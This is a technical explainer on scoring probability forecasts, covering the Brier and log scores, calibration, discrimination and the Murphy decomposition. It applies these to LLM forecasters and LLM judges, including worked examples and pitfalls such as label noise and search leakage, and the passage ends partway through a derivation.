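# Decomposing forecast scores to diagnose errors in AI forecasters and AI judges

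## Scores, calibration, discrimination and base rates

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an event is, such as 0.7 for rain tomorrow or 0.05 for a borrower's default. One outcome can hardly show whether a forecast was right, since a day with a 70% chance of rain may well stay dry, but a few hundred forecasts can be assessed together. The forecaster's record is the list of stated probabilities and the outcomes that followed, and a scoring rule reduces it to one average penalty. Score decomposition splits that average into parts to find out why it is high or low. Meteorologists and statisticians developed the methods, largely for weather forecasts. Researchers now apply them to large language models, which output probabilities both when forecasting events and when judging other models' answers.

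### Why a forecaster and a judge leave the same record

An AI forecaster receives a question about the future and returns a probability. For *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) compiled 287 such questions, all posed as of 1 July 2026. One is whether the first estimate of British GDP growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. The Office for National Statistics published the answer on 13 August, and the outcome is recorded as 1 for yes or 0 for no. The record has the same form in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), although the models there saw only the wording of a prediction-market question, while those in the first test could search pages published before the forecast date.

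An AI judge is a model that evaluates an output, usually an answer from another model. In the formal setup of *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an examinee model answers a question, the judge returns a verdict of 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect), and a separate ground-truth label, also 1 or 0, records whether the answer is correct. The verdict alone doesn't show how confident the judge is, but many judges can also provide a degree of confidence. The small classifier in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) outputs a probability that the answer is correct, and the judges in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) give a probability that answer A beats answer B.

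A judge that states that probability instead of a verdict is forecasting the label. The event is that the answer is correct, safe or preferred. This event is settled before the judge sees the answer, but the arithmetic is the same because the judge must state a probability without seeing the label. Forecasters and judges therefore both produce what Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, write as a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x is the stated probability and y is the outcome.

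### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the two columns of the record:

BS = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. Older papers sometimes report scores twice as large because they add the squared errors for both outcomes, such as "rain" and "no rain". Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, attributes the difference to tradition and taste.

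The log score charges the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

LogS(x, y) = −y ln x − (1 − y) ln(1 − x)

The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecast gives an event a probability of 0.9 and the event doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.81 and the log score is 2.30. For a forecast of 0.99 the scores are 0.98 and 4.61, and for a forecast of 1 they are 1 and infinity. A single wrong forecast of 1 therefore makes the average log score infinite. Dimitriadis and colleagues show a real case among four systems that forecast solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency's system had an infinite log score, although its Brier score of 0.184 ranked third.

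Both scores are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let p be the forecaster's belief that the event will happen, x the probability it states, and Y the outcome. Then

E[(x − Y)²] = p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

 = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last part, p(1 − p), does not contain x, so the forecast cannot affect it. The first part is zero when x = p and positive otherwise. Only an honest forecast therefore gives the lowest expected score, which is why statisticians call the score *strictly* proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 from saying 0.7, 0.25 from saying 0.5, and 0.30 from saying 1.

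Some sensible-looking scores lack this property, such as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Under that score, the same person expects a penalty of 0.42 for honestly forecasting 0.7 but only 0.30 for forecasting 1, so exaggerating lowers the expected penalty. A developer who trained a model on this score would teach it to round its beliefs to 0 or 1.

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster can't improve its expected score by misreporting its beliefs. But those beliefs may still be inaccurate, and a poor score alone doesn't show what is wrong with them.

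### Calibration, discrimination and base rate

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days, and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster uses. Likewise, when a calibrated judge gives answers an 80% chance of being correct, 80% of them are correct. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes language-model judges as generally overconfident, meaning that their stated confidence exceeds their accuracy.

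Discrimination is the ability to give different probabilities to cases with different event rates. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of meteorologists, uses an invented year of daily rain forecasts to illustrate its measures. On 120 days the forecast was "rain", and rain fell on 82 of them, or 68%. On the other 245 days the forecast was "no rain", and rain fell on 23, or 9%. Those forecasts sort wet days from dry ones fairly well, with no probability in sight. (Meteorologists often say "resolution" when they group the days by forecast, as here, and keep "discrimination" for grouping them by outcome.)

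A forecaster can have good discrimination without good calibration, or the reverse. One who says 0.6 before every wet day and 0.4 before every dry day discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because it rains on all of the 0.6 days and none of the 0.4 days. One who repeats the long-run frequency of rain every morning may be perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish wet days from dry ones. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration after the fact, but cannot improve resolution. Correction changes the probability given to each group of days that shared a forecast, but not which days are in the group.

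The base rate is the share of cases in a record in which the event happened. Meteorologists call it climatology. In the Joint Working Group's invented year, it is 105 days out of 365, or 29%. The base rate depends on the questions, not the forecaster, but it strongly affects the score. A constant forecast equal to a base rate of p has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the events happen, 0.09 when one in ten does, and about 0.01 when one in a hundred does. If 90% of the answers a judge reviews are correct, it can score 0.09 by giving 0.9 every time, without reading any of them. A forecaster would need real skill to score 0.09 on evenly split questions.

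This makes raw scores risky to compare. In *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a study of how new words spread, forecasts scored 0.067 in one experiment and a worse 0.115 in another. The two experiments had different base rates, and according to the study, comparing the raw scores overstates the loss of calibration and understates the loss of information.

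### Two forecasters with the same score

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, assign probabilities to the same 100 events, 40 of which happen. A assigns 0.5 to every event. B assigns 0.1 to half of them and 0.9 to the other half.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Questions | Events | Non-events | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| B | 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
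| B | 0.9 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |

A's squared error is 0.25 on every question, so its Brier score is 0.25. When B forecasts 0.1, its squared errors are 0.81 for each of 10 events and 0.01 for each of 40 non-events, which sum to 8.5. When B forecasts 0.9, they are 0.01 for each of 30 events and 0.81 for each of 20 non-events, which sum to 16.5. B's total over the 100 questions is 25, so its Brier score is also 0.25.

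A's forecast of 50% is close to the actual rate of 40%, but it doesn't separate likelier events from less likely ones. B's forecasts do, since events in B's upper group happened three times as often as those in the lower group. However, B's forecasts are far too extreme, especially at the top, where events given a probability of 0.9 happened only 60% of the time. A reader who knew B's record could correct for this by reading 0.1 as 0.2 and 0.9 as 0.6, and would then have useful forecasts. Adjusting A's 0.5 can't show which events are likelier, because A gave every question the same probability.

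Average bias doesn't distinguish A from B either. Their stated probabilities both average 0.5, so each overpredicts by ten percentage points. Both also do worse than a constant forecast of 0.4, which scores 0.24. Someone who saw only the scores might reasonably discard both, but discarding B would be a mistake.

Real models can resemble B, ranking cases well but assigning poorly calibrated probabilities. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models biological hypotheses, such as that a drug raises the activity of a particular gene in a line of cancer cells, along with results from related experiments. The models had to state the probability that each hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true, so a constant forecast of 0.5 would get a Brier score of 0.25. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave a randomly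 chosen true hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one about three times in four (0.737 and 0.752, where guessing would give 0.5). However, neither model's Brier score was significantly better than the constant forecast's. Their probabilities were mostly too low, so their error differed in direction from B's.

### From Brier's score to the joint distribution

Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to hedge. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) explained that forecasters who know the scoring system may find it easier to play the system than to analyse the weather. He gave the example of ten actual rain forecasts, three of them followed by rain. They scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, while a forecaster who could not tell the days apart and said 0.3 each time would have scored 0.42.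 In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace the general idea of propriety to I. J. Good in 1952 and the word "proper" to Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy in 1968. Good also proposed the log score.

Brier's three-page paper also analyses forecasts in more detail than a single score allows. He compared the stated probabilities in a longer series of 85 forecasts with how often it rained, and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. He added that this comparison was not enough, because one also needs to know how often the forecaster used each probability. Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) formalized these observations by splitting the Brier score into three terms for the uncertainty of the events, the reliability of the forecasts and their resolution.

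*A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) starts from the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, which is the share of cases with each combination of stated probability and result. For B, 10% of the questions combine a forecast of 0.1 with an event, 40% combine 0.1 with a non-event, 30% combine 0.9 with an event, and 20% combine 0.9 with a non-event. Every score, curve and diagram of B's performance summarizes those four numbers.

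One can group B's cases by forecast or by outcome. Grouping by forecast shows how often B used each probability and how often the event then occurred, which was 60% of the time after a forecast of 0.9 and 20% after the other forecasts. Grouping by outcome gives the base rate, 40%, and shows that B had assigned 0.9 to 30 of the 40 events but only 20 of the 60 non-events. Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, notes that the joint distribution omits the order of the cases in time. It holds everything else in the record that a diagnosis can use.

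### The three questions of a diagnosis

Calibration is how closely each stated probability matches how often events given that probability occur. A's only stated probability is ten percentage points too high. B's forecasts are ten points too low at 0.1 and thirty points too high at 0.9.

*Do the probabilities separate cases?* A's cannot, because there is only one of them. B's do, to a useful though far from perfect degree.

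Checking whether the questions have changed requires a second record for comparison. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations; otherwise a difference may reflect how predictable the events were. A change of questions can also make a forecaster look better calibrated. If 50 of the next 100 events happen, Forecaster A's 0.5 becomes perfectly calibrated, though A has done nothing differently and its Brier score is still 0.25.

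Wilks examined seasonal outlooks from the US Climate Prediction Center, which gave probabilities that a coming season would fall in the lower, middle or upper third of the range observed from 1961 to 1990. The years 1995–98 were warmer and wetter than that reference period, but the average forecast stayed close to one third for each category, so the overall skill scores were very low. However, when Wilks examined the joint distribution of temperature forecasts and outcomes, he found that outcomes given higher probabilities consistently occurred more often, even for outlooks issued a year ahead. The forecasters could tell likelier warm seasons from less likely ones, but they had started from the wrong base rate.

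## Collecting the probabilities and outcomes to be scored

Every later step of a diagnosis depends on the recorded probabilities and outcomes, so a mistake in collecting them can look like a fault in the forecaster. A model can seem overconfident because a researcher read its confidence in the wrong place or because the labels are wrong. It can also seem very accurate because its search results contained the answers.

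### Three ways to get a probability

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. A model also writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token, so a researcher can read the probability it assigned to the "A" or "B" of a verdict. A third method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the replies, and count the answers. If a judge picks the same answer in eight of ten runs, that answer gets a probability of 0.8.

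The share of runs that give the same answer measures consistency, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time gets 1.0. A token probability is the chance that the model writes certain words, which may differ from the chance that they are true. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these signals are not interchangeable and that evaluators should state which one they are testing.

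*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared all three methods on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and no method had the lowest error for every judge. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 64% of the time whether it stated its confidence or voted over ten runs, but its calibration error was 18 percentage points for stated confidence and 35 for the share of runs. GPT-4.1's error was 26 points for stated confidence, 35 for the share of runs and 34 for token probabilities. For DeepSeek-R1, stated confidence had the largest error, at about 12 points, compared with about 7 for each of the other two methods.

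An experiment in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* shows the difference in more detail. It used 490 pairs of answers, labelled A and B (these labels don't refer to the two forecasters). The event was that A is better, and the table sorts the pairs by its probability.

| Probability range | Mean stated probability | A was better | Error | Mean token probability | A was better | Error |
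|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The mean error is 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. This mean weights every bin equally, regardless of how many pairs it contains. The paper gives no counts per bin, but most token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the errors were 0.29 and 0.37. Weighting the bins by size would probably increase the mean error for token probabilities, but the effect on the mean for stated probabilities is unknown.

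The paper attributes this to the model being very sure which letter it will write when asked for a bare verdict, even when the letter is wrong. However, the two columns also come from different prompts, one asking for a verdict and the other only for a probability, so the experiment compares two whole procedures.

The prompt alone can change whether a model's token probabilities look overconfident or underconfident. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of factual questions, for 20 combinations. They held each answer, its stated probability and its label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probability. After the bare question, the token probability averaged 0.15, and the models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, it averaged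 0.73, and the models looked overconfident in all 20. The chance that a correct answer had a higher token probability than an incorrect one also rose, from 0.57 to 0.76. The same measure was 0.70 for the stated probabilities, so someone who used only one of the two prompts could have reported either signal as the better one.

Stated probabilities also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) told judges that they had been consistently overconfident and had them argue both sides before deciding. GPT-4.1's calibration error fell from 11.2% to 4.4%, and most of the improvement across models came from the warning. A stated probability is often the only one available. According to Hsiao, Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities, Google's Gemini stopped returning them with version 3.0 Pro, and GPT-5.2 and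 GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations.

### Which event a pairwise judge is forecasting

A forecasting question specifies the event whose probability is scored, but when a judge compares two answers, the researcher has to choose that event. "The first answer is better" is a bad choice because the order of the answers in the prompt is arbitrary. For example, a judge might always give the first answer a 0.7 probability of being better, regardless of its content. If the prompt always puts model X's answer first, and X's answers are better 70% of the time, the judge looks perfectly calibrated. If the researcher swapped the order, the judge would give the same answers from X a probability of 0.3.

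Showing every pair in both orders exposes a judge's preference for one position only if the event is the same in both orders. If the event is "the first answer is better", each pair without a tie supplies one event and one non-event, so the base rate is 50% regardless of the answers. The event should instead be "X's answer is better than Y's", with X and Y fixed before the judge sees the pair. If Y's answer comes first and the judge gives it a 0.7 probability of being better, the researcher records 0.3 for X. This conversion assumes there are no ties, so a record that allows them needs a rule for counting them. The event also can't depend on the label. On JudgeBench, "the correct answer is better" is always true, so there is nothing to forecast.

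Many studies, including that of Tian and colleagues, instead record the judge's confidence in the answer it chose, with an outcome of 1 if the choice was right. This changes the diagnosis even when the score stays the same. For example, suppose a judge gives X's answer 0.9 in 50 pairs, of which X wins 45, and 0.1 in another 50, of which X wins 5. For the fixed event "X's answer is better", the judge is calibrated and separates X's wins from its losses very well. If the same judgments are recorded as confidence in the chosen answer, all 100 rows have a probability of 0.9, and 90 of the choices are right. The Brier score is 0.09 both times, because reversing the probability and the outcome together leaves the squared error unchanged. But the second record contains only one probability, so it shows no discrimination, and its score is that of a constant forecast of 0.9 when the base rate is 90%.

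Either record is valid, but they measure different abilities, so comparing a number from one with a number from the other is misleading. The probability of the fixed event tests whether the judge can tell better answers from worse ones, and its confidence in the chosen answer tests whether it can tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

### Labels that may be wrong

Forecasting questions usually resolve in public, but not always correctly. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note that Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, has repeatedly had mistaken or disputed resolutions, and that using an AI search tool to resolve questions gives error rates of 1–5%.

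The outcomes used to score an AI judge are often less reliable, because many are human opinions. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, experts rated each summary on several criteria. Hsiao reports their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.80 on whether a summary was faithful to its source, but only 0.40 on whether it covered what was important.

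Random label errors make a good judge look overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge gives a probability of 0.9 to 500 answers, of which 450 are correct, and 0.1 to another 500, of which 50 are correct. If annotators mislabel 10% of the answers at random, about 82% of the first group and 18% of the second will be labeled correct.

| Stated probability | Answers | Really correct | Correct answers mislabelled | Incorrect answers mislabelled | Labelled correct |
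|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 450 (90%) | 45 | 5 | 410 (82%) |
| 0.1 | 500 | 50 (10%) | 5 | 45 | 90 (18%) |

The judge now seems too extreme at both ends, and its Brier score has risen from 0.09 to 0.154. In general, if a share η of labels flips at random, answers with a true probability p carry the label "correct" with frequency

η + (1 − 2η)p

A judge that gives probability 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every incorrect one would appear to be right only 90% of the time, and its log score would be infinite.

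Wrong labels distort incentives even under a proper scoring rule, because the rule rewards honest forecasts of the label rather than of the truth. Paleka and colleagues calculate the effect on the log score when true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 10% of labels flipped, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities expects a score of 0.600. One who keeps every forecast between 0.17 and 0.83 expects a better (lower) score of 0.582.

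Errors in one direction produce a different false diagnosis. If the annotators pass a tenth of the incorrect answers but never reject a correct one, the two groups appear to be 91% and 19% correct, and the judge's probabilities seem too low. So it's worth having someone carefully relabel a random sample before blaming the judge. If the errors are random, inverting the formula recovers the true rate, (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 90%. Meteorologists have a similar problem with faulty measurements, and *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) models the observation as an unseen true value distorted by error.

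### Answers the forecaster could already know

Waiting for events to happen takes months, so researchers often run backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already resolved. A backtest measures forecasting skill only to the extent that the model has no information about the outcomes.

A model's training data may contain the answer to a question it is asked to forecast. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data reached roughly the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September, scored 0.204. On questions too recent for either model's training data, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored slightly worse than GPT-5.1. Telling models to ignore what they had learned after a given date closed only 48% of the performance gap, across nine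 models, between questions they could have seen answered and questions they could not.

Published cutoff dates also need care. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer of a few months, or using the model's release date as a firm limit. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* leaves a six-month buffer but applies one boundary, 30 June 2025, to all its models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data ran to January 2026. At least 480 of the 1,152 "post-cutoff" questions in its record resolved before then, so memory may have improved its score on them.

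Later information can also leak in through search, since many backtests let the model search the web with a date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked Google's filter on 393 resolved questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, a page gave the answer. One page was a database of missile launches, first published in 2017 but updated until 2023. Another was a 2016 article with a box of related stories, including one about a launch in December 2023. On 93 questions, a model's Brier score fell from 0.242 when it read only pages free of later information to 0.108 when it read pages with strong leaks. Anyone decomposing the second score would mistake the effect of the leaks for excellent discrimination by the model.

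Filtering the pages for later facts helps, but some leaks get through. In *OracleProto* (2026), an audit of 10,000 search results that had passed such a filter found 137 leaks, or 1.37%. If leaks were spread evenly, a forecaster that read 50 results would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one.

Some backtest questions reveal their answer because only one outcome could have resolved by the time of the test. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. In a backtest run in 2025, the answer can only be no, because a yes could not have resolved before 2026. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have resolved by the time of the test. They also point out that a model with access to a prediction market can copy its price, in which case the discrimination in the record comes from the market's traders.

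### Which questions reach the record

People write forecasting questions about what interests them, and news reports are more likely to cover things that happened than things that didn't. Paleka and colleagues found this bias in questions that language models had generated from news articles. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. It resolved yes because the question came from a report of the discovery. A sensible forecaster would give such events very low probabilities and then appear badly miscalibrated. In another case, a small classifier from 2021 that was given no documents reached up to 80% accuracy on a set of four-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. It had presumably learned patterns in how the questions were written.

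The outcomes of different questions can also share a cause. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hidden coin flip that sets the probability of every event in a series to either 2/3 or 1/3. An honest forecaster who can't see the coin gives each event a probability of 1/2. But in any one series about two-thirds or one-third of the events happen, so this forecaster looks miscalibrated by 17 percentage points, however long the series. A forecaster who always says 2/3 gets a better log score half the time (0.64 against 0.69, where lower is better) and a much worse one otherwise (0.87). An election can affect hundreds of political questions in the same way. The remedy is to collect forecasts from several separate periods, because more questions from the same period would still share the cause.

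Finally, some replies contain no usable probability, and these are rarely a random sample. In Kim and Kang's data, the worst case was a model whose long answers often hit the length limit before it gave a probability. Suppose Forecaster B's replies were cut off in this way on 10 of the 20 questions where it would have given 0.9 and the event did not happen. On the remaining 90 questions, its Brier score would be 0.19 instead of 0.25, and events in its upper group would seem to happen 75% of the time instead of 60%.

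Filling the gaps with 0.5 would hardly help, as B would still score 0.19. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Sonnet 4.6 has about 700 fewer usable answers than each of the other models, and the paper compares two models only on questions that both answered. This is fairer than filling gaps, but it would still turn the tie between A and B into a clear win for B, because A would score 0.25 on B's 90 questions. It is safer to repeat the failed requests with a higher length limit, keep a row for every failure that remains, and report how many there are.

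### The fields of a record

A record that allows someone else to check for these errors needs eight fields.

| Field | For a forecaster | For a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Full wording and the rule for resolving it | The task, the answers under fixed names, and the event |
| Category | Topic and where the question came from | Type of task and the criterion for judging it |
| Date | When the model made the forecast and when the question resolved | When the model gave the judgment |
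| Model version | Exact version, training cutoff, prompt, settings and search tools | Exact version, prompt and settings |
| Run | Number of the repetition | Number of the repetition and the order of the answers |
| Probability | Probability of the event, how the researcher obtained it, and the raw reply; blank if unreadable | The same, with the judge's verdict alongside |
| Outcome | 1 or 0; blank until the question resolves | 1 or 0, with the rule for ties |
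| Source of the outcome | Who published the result, and when | The person, test or model that assigned the label, and any disagreement |

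## Splitting the Brier score into three parts

Murphy's three terms come from grouping the rows of a complete record by stated probability and checking how often the event happened in each group. They add up exactly to the Brier score when every row in a group has the same stated probability, as in the records of A and B.

### Deriving the identity

Let group k contain nₖ of the record's n cases, all with the stated probability xₖ. The event happened in a share ȳₖ of the group's cases and in a share ȳ, the base rate, of all n cases.

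The first step is to find the mean squared error within one group. A share ȳₖ of its cases have a squared error of (1 − xₖ)², and the rest have xₖ². The mean is

ȳₖ(1 − xₖ)² + (1 − ȳₖ)xₖ² = (xₖ − ȳₖ)² + ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ)

This is the equation that proved the Brier score proper, with the observed share in place of the forecaster's belief. Averaging over the groups, each weighted by its share of the cases, gives

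BS = Σ (nₖ/n)(xₖ − ȳₖ)² + Σ (nₖ/n) ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ)

The second step splits the last sum. Outcomes are all 0 or 1, so their variance over the whole record is ȳ(1 − ȳ). That variance equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance between the groups' averages:

ȳ(1 − ȳ) = Σ (nₖ/n) ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ) + Σ (nₖ/n)(ȳₖ − ȳ)²

Solving this for the variance inside the groups and substituting it into the previous equation gives Murphy's identity:

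BS = Σ (nₖ/n)(xₖ − ȳₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/n)(ȳₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

 = REL − RES + UNC

Murphy's own proof, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, was much longer. According to Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Murphy repeatedly solved quadratic equations and used geometric arguments.

### What the terms measure

REL, the miscalibration term, is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed shares. It is zero for a calibrated forecaster. Its older name, "reliability", is confusing because a high value is bad. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) suggests "miscalibration" as a better label. RES, the discrimination term, is the average squared gap between the groups' observed shares and the base rate. It is zero if the event happened equally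 often in every group. UNC, the uncertainty term, is the score of a constant forecast equal to the base rate.

For A and B the gaps are as follows.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Share of questions | Share that happened | Squared gap from stated probability | Squared gap from base rate (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

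B's REL is 0.05, the average of 0.01 and 0.09, and its RES is 0.04. Both forecasters answered the same questions, so UNC is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for each.

| Forecaster | REL | RES | UNC | REL − RES + UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

All three terms are in squared probability, so their square roots are easier to read. B's REL of 0.05 corresponds to a typical gap of about 22 percentage points between forecast and frequency, and its RES of 0.04 means its groups lie 20 points from the base rate. UNC can't exceed 0.25, RES can't exceed UNC, and REL can't exceed 1. These limits double on Brier's original scale, so Merkle and Hartman give REL a maximum of 2.

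When two forecasters answer the same questions and get the same score, they must also have the same REL − RES, which is 0.01 for both A and B. Merkle and Hartman point out that neither forecaster can then be better on both terms. They describe the terms as correlated for this kind of reason, whereas Zhu and Ebert call calibration and resolution independent attributes. The two descriptions are compatible, because recalibration changes REL alone, but if two forecasters have the same score on the same questions, the one with the higher REL must also have the higher RES.

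UNC gives a fairer baseline when the questions differ. In *External Correspondence*, Yates (1982) imagines two diagnosticians with different patients. The first scores 0.13 on patients of whom 10% have the disease, and the second scores 0.23 on patients of whom 45% do. UNC is 0.09 for the first group and 0.2475 for the second. The first diagnostician has the lower (better) score, but would have done better by giving every patient a 10% chance of disease. The second did slightly better than a constant forecast of 45%.

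### What recalibration would recover

Siegert's proof shows that each term is also a difference between the scores of two forecasts. Suppose we replace each stated probability with the share of cases in its group where the event happened. A's 0.5 becomes 0.4, and B's 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.2 and 0.6. A's score falls to 0.24, and B's falls to 0.20, the average of 0.2 × 0.8 and 0.6 × 0.4.

REL is how much this correction improves the score, 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B. RES is how much the corrected forecasts beat the base rate, 0 for A and 0.04 for B. It measures the difference in information between the two forecasters, which can't be seen from their equal scores of 0.25. The correction is perfect here because it uses the same outcomes it is scored on. A correction learned from past outcomes would usually improve the score less.

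The same idea gives an older, two-part version of the decomposition, which Yates credits to Frederick Sanders in 1963. It stops after the first step of the derivation:

BS = REL + Σ (nₖ/n) ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ)

The second part, which statisticians call refinement, equals UNC − RES. It is the score that remains after perfect recalibration, so lower is better. A's is 0.24 and B's is 0.20. Sanders called this part "resolution", but Murphy later used that word for RES, which should be high, so readers of older papers need to check which meaning applies.

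*On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) proves that every strictly proper score splits into calibration and refinement, and that recalibration removes the first part without changing the second. (A later section applies this to the log score.) The paper also defines refinement without choosing a score. A calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as a rival if someone could imitate the rival's forecasts by randomly altering that forecaster's own. For example, anyone who has B's corrected forecasts can reproduce A's by saying 0.4 every time, but nobody can recover B's two groups from A's single number. Corrected B therefore beats corrected A under every strictly proper score, so the conclusion that B has more information does not depend on using the Brier score.

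This connection with proper scoring is also a reason to prefer Murphy's terms to some popular alternatives. Delong and Wüthrich (2026) show in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* that the Gini score, a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, weights errors differently depending on the model being assessed, so using it to compare two models can be misleading.

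Siegert argues that the base rate is often too weak a reference, because a forecaster gets credit for patterns that anyone could have used. He analysed forecasts of average European summer temperatures, which were rising over the period, using a score for numerical forecasts. With the long-run distribution of temperatures as the reference, the uncertainty term was 0.215 K and the discrimination term was 0.079 K. With a simple forecast based on the previous summer as the reference, they fell to 0.179 K and 0.043 K. The miscalibration term doesn't involve the reference, so it was 0.0016 K both times. Someone who scores an AI forecaster on a series with an obvious trend could make the same substitution.

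### A forecaster that is always wrong

RES can't show whether the event happened more or less often when the forecaster gave higher probabilities, because it depends on how often the event happened in each group and not on the probability the forecaster gave that group.

In a deliberately absurd example from Yates, an analyst forecasts whether the Dow Jones average will rise, using only even tenths (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on) before every rise and only odd tenths otherwise. The Dow either always rises or never rises after a given forecast value, so RES is at its maximum, although the forecasts are useless taken at face value.

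A forecaster that is always exactly wrong also has maximal RES. Suppose it gives 0 to each of the 40 events that happened in the running example and 1 to each of the 60 that did not. The squared gap between forecast and frequency is 1 in both groups, so REL is 1, its maximum. RES is

0.4 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.4)² = 0.144 + 0.096 = 0.24

which equals UNC. The Brier score is 1 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 1, the worst possible, yet someone who read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 would have perfect forecasts.

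A partial reversal is harder to notice. If B had said 0.9 for its lower group and 0.1 for its upper one, RES would still be 0.04, but REL would rise from 0.05 to 0.37 and the score from 0.25 to 0.57. A clerical error could reverse a pairwise judge's forecasts in the same way. If the judge gives the probability that X's answer is better and the researcher records it as the probability for Y, REL and the total score get worse but RES doesn't change, so the researcher may blame the judge's calibration.

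Yates proposed a different decomposition that does show the direction:

BS = UNC + Var(x) + (x̄ − ȳ)² − 2 Cov(x, y)

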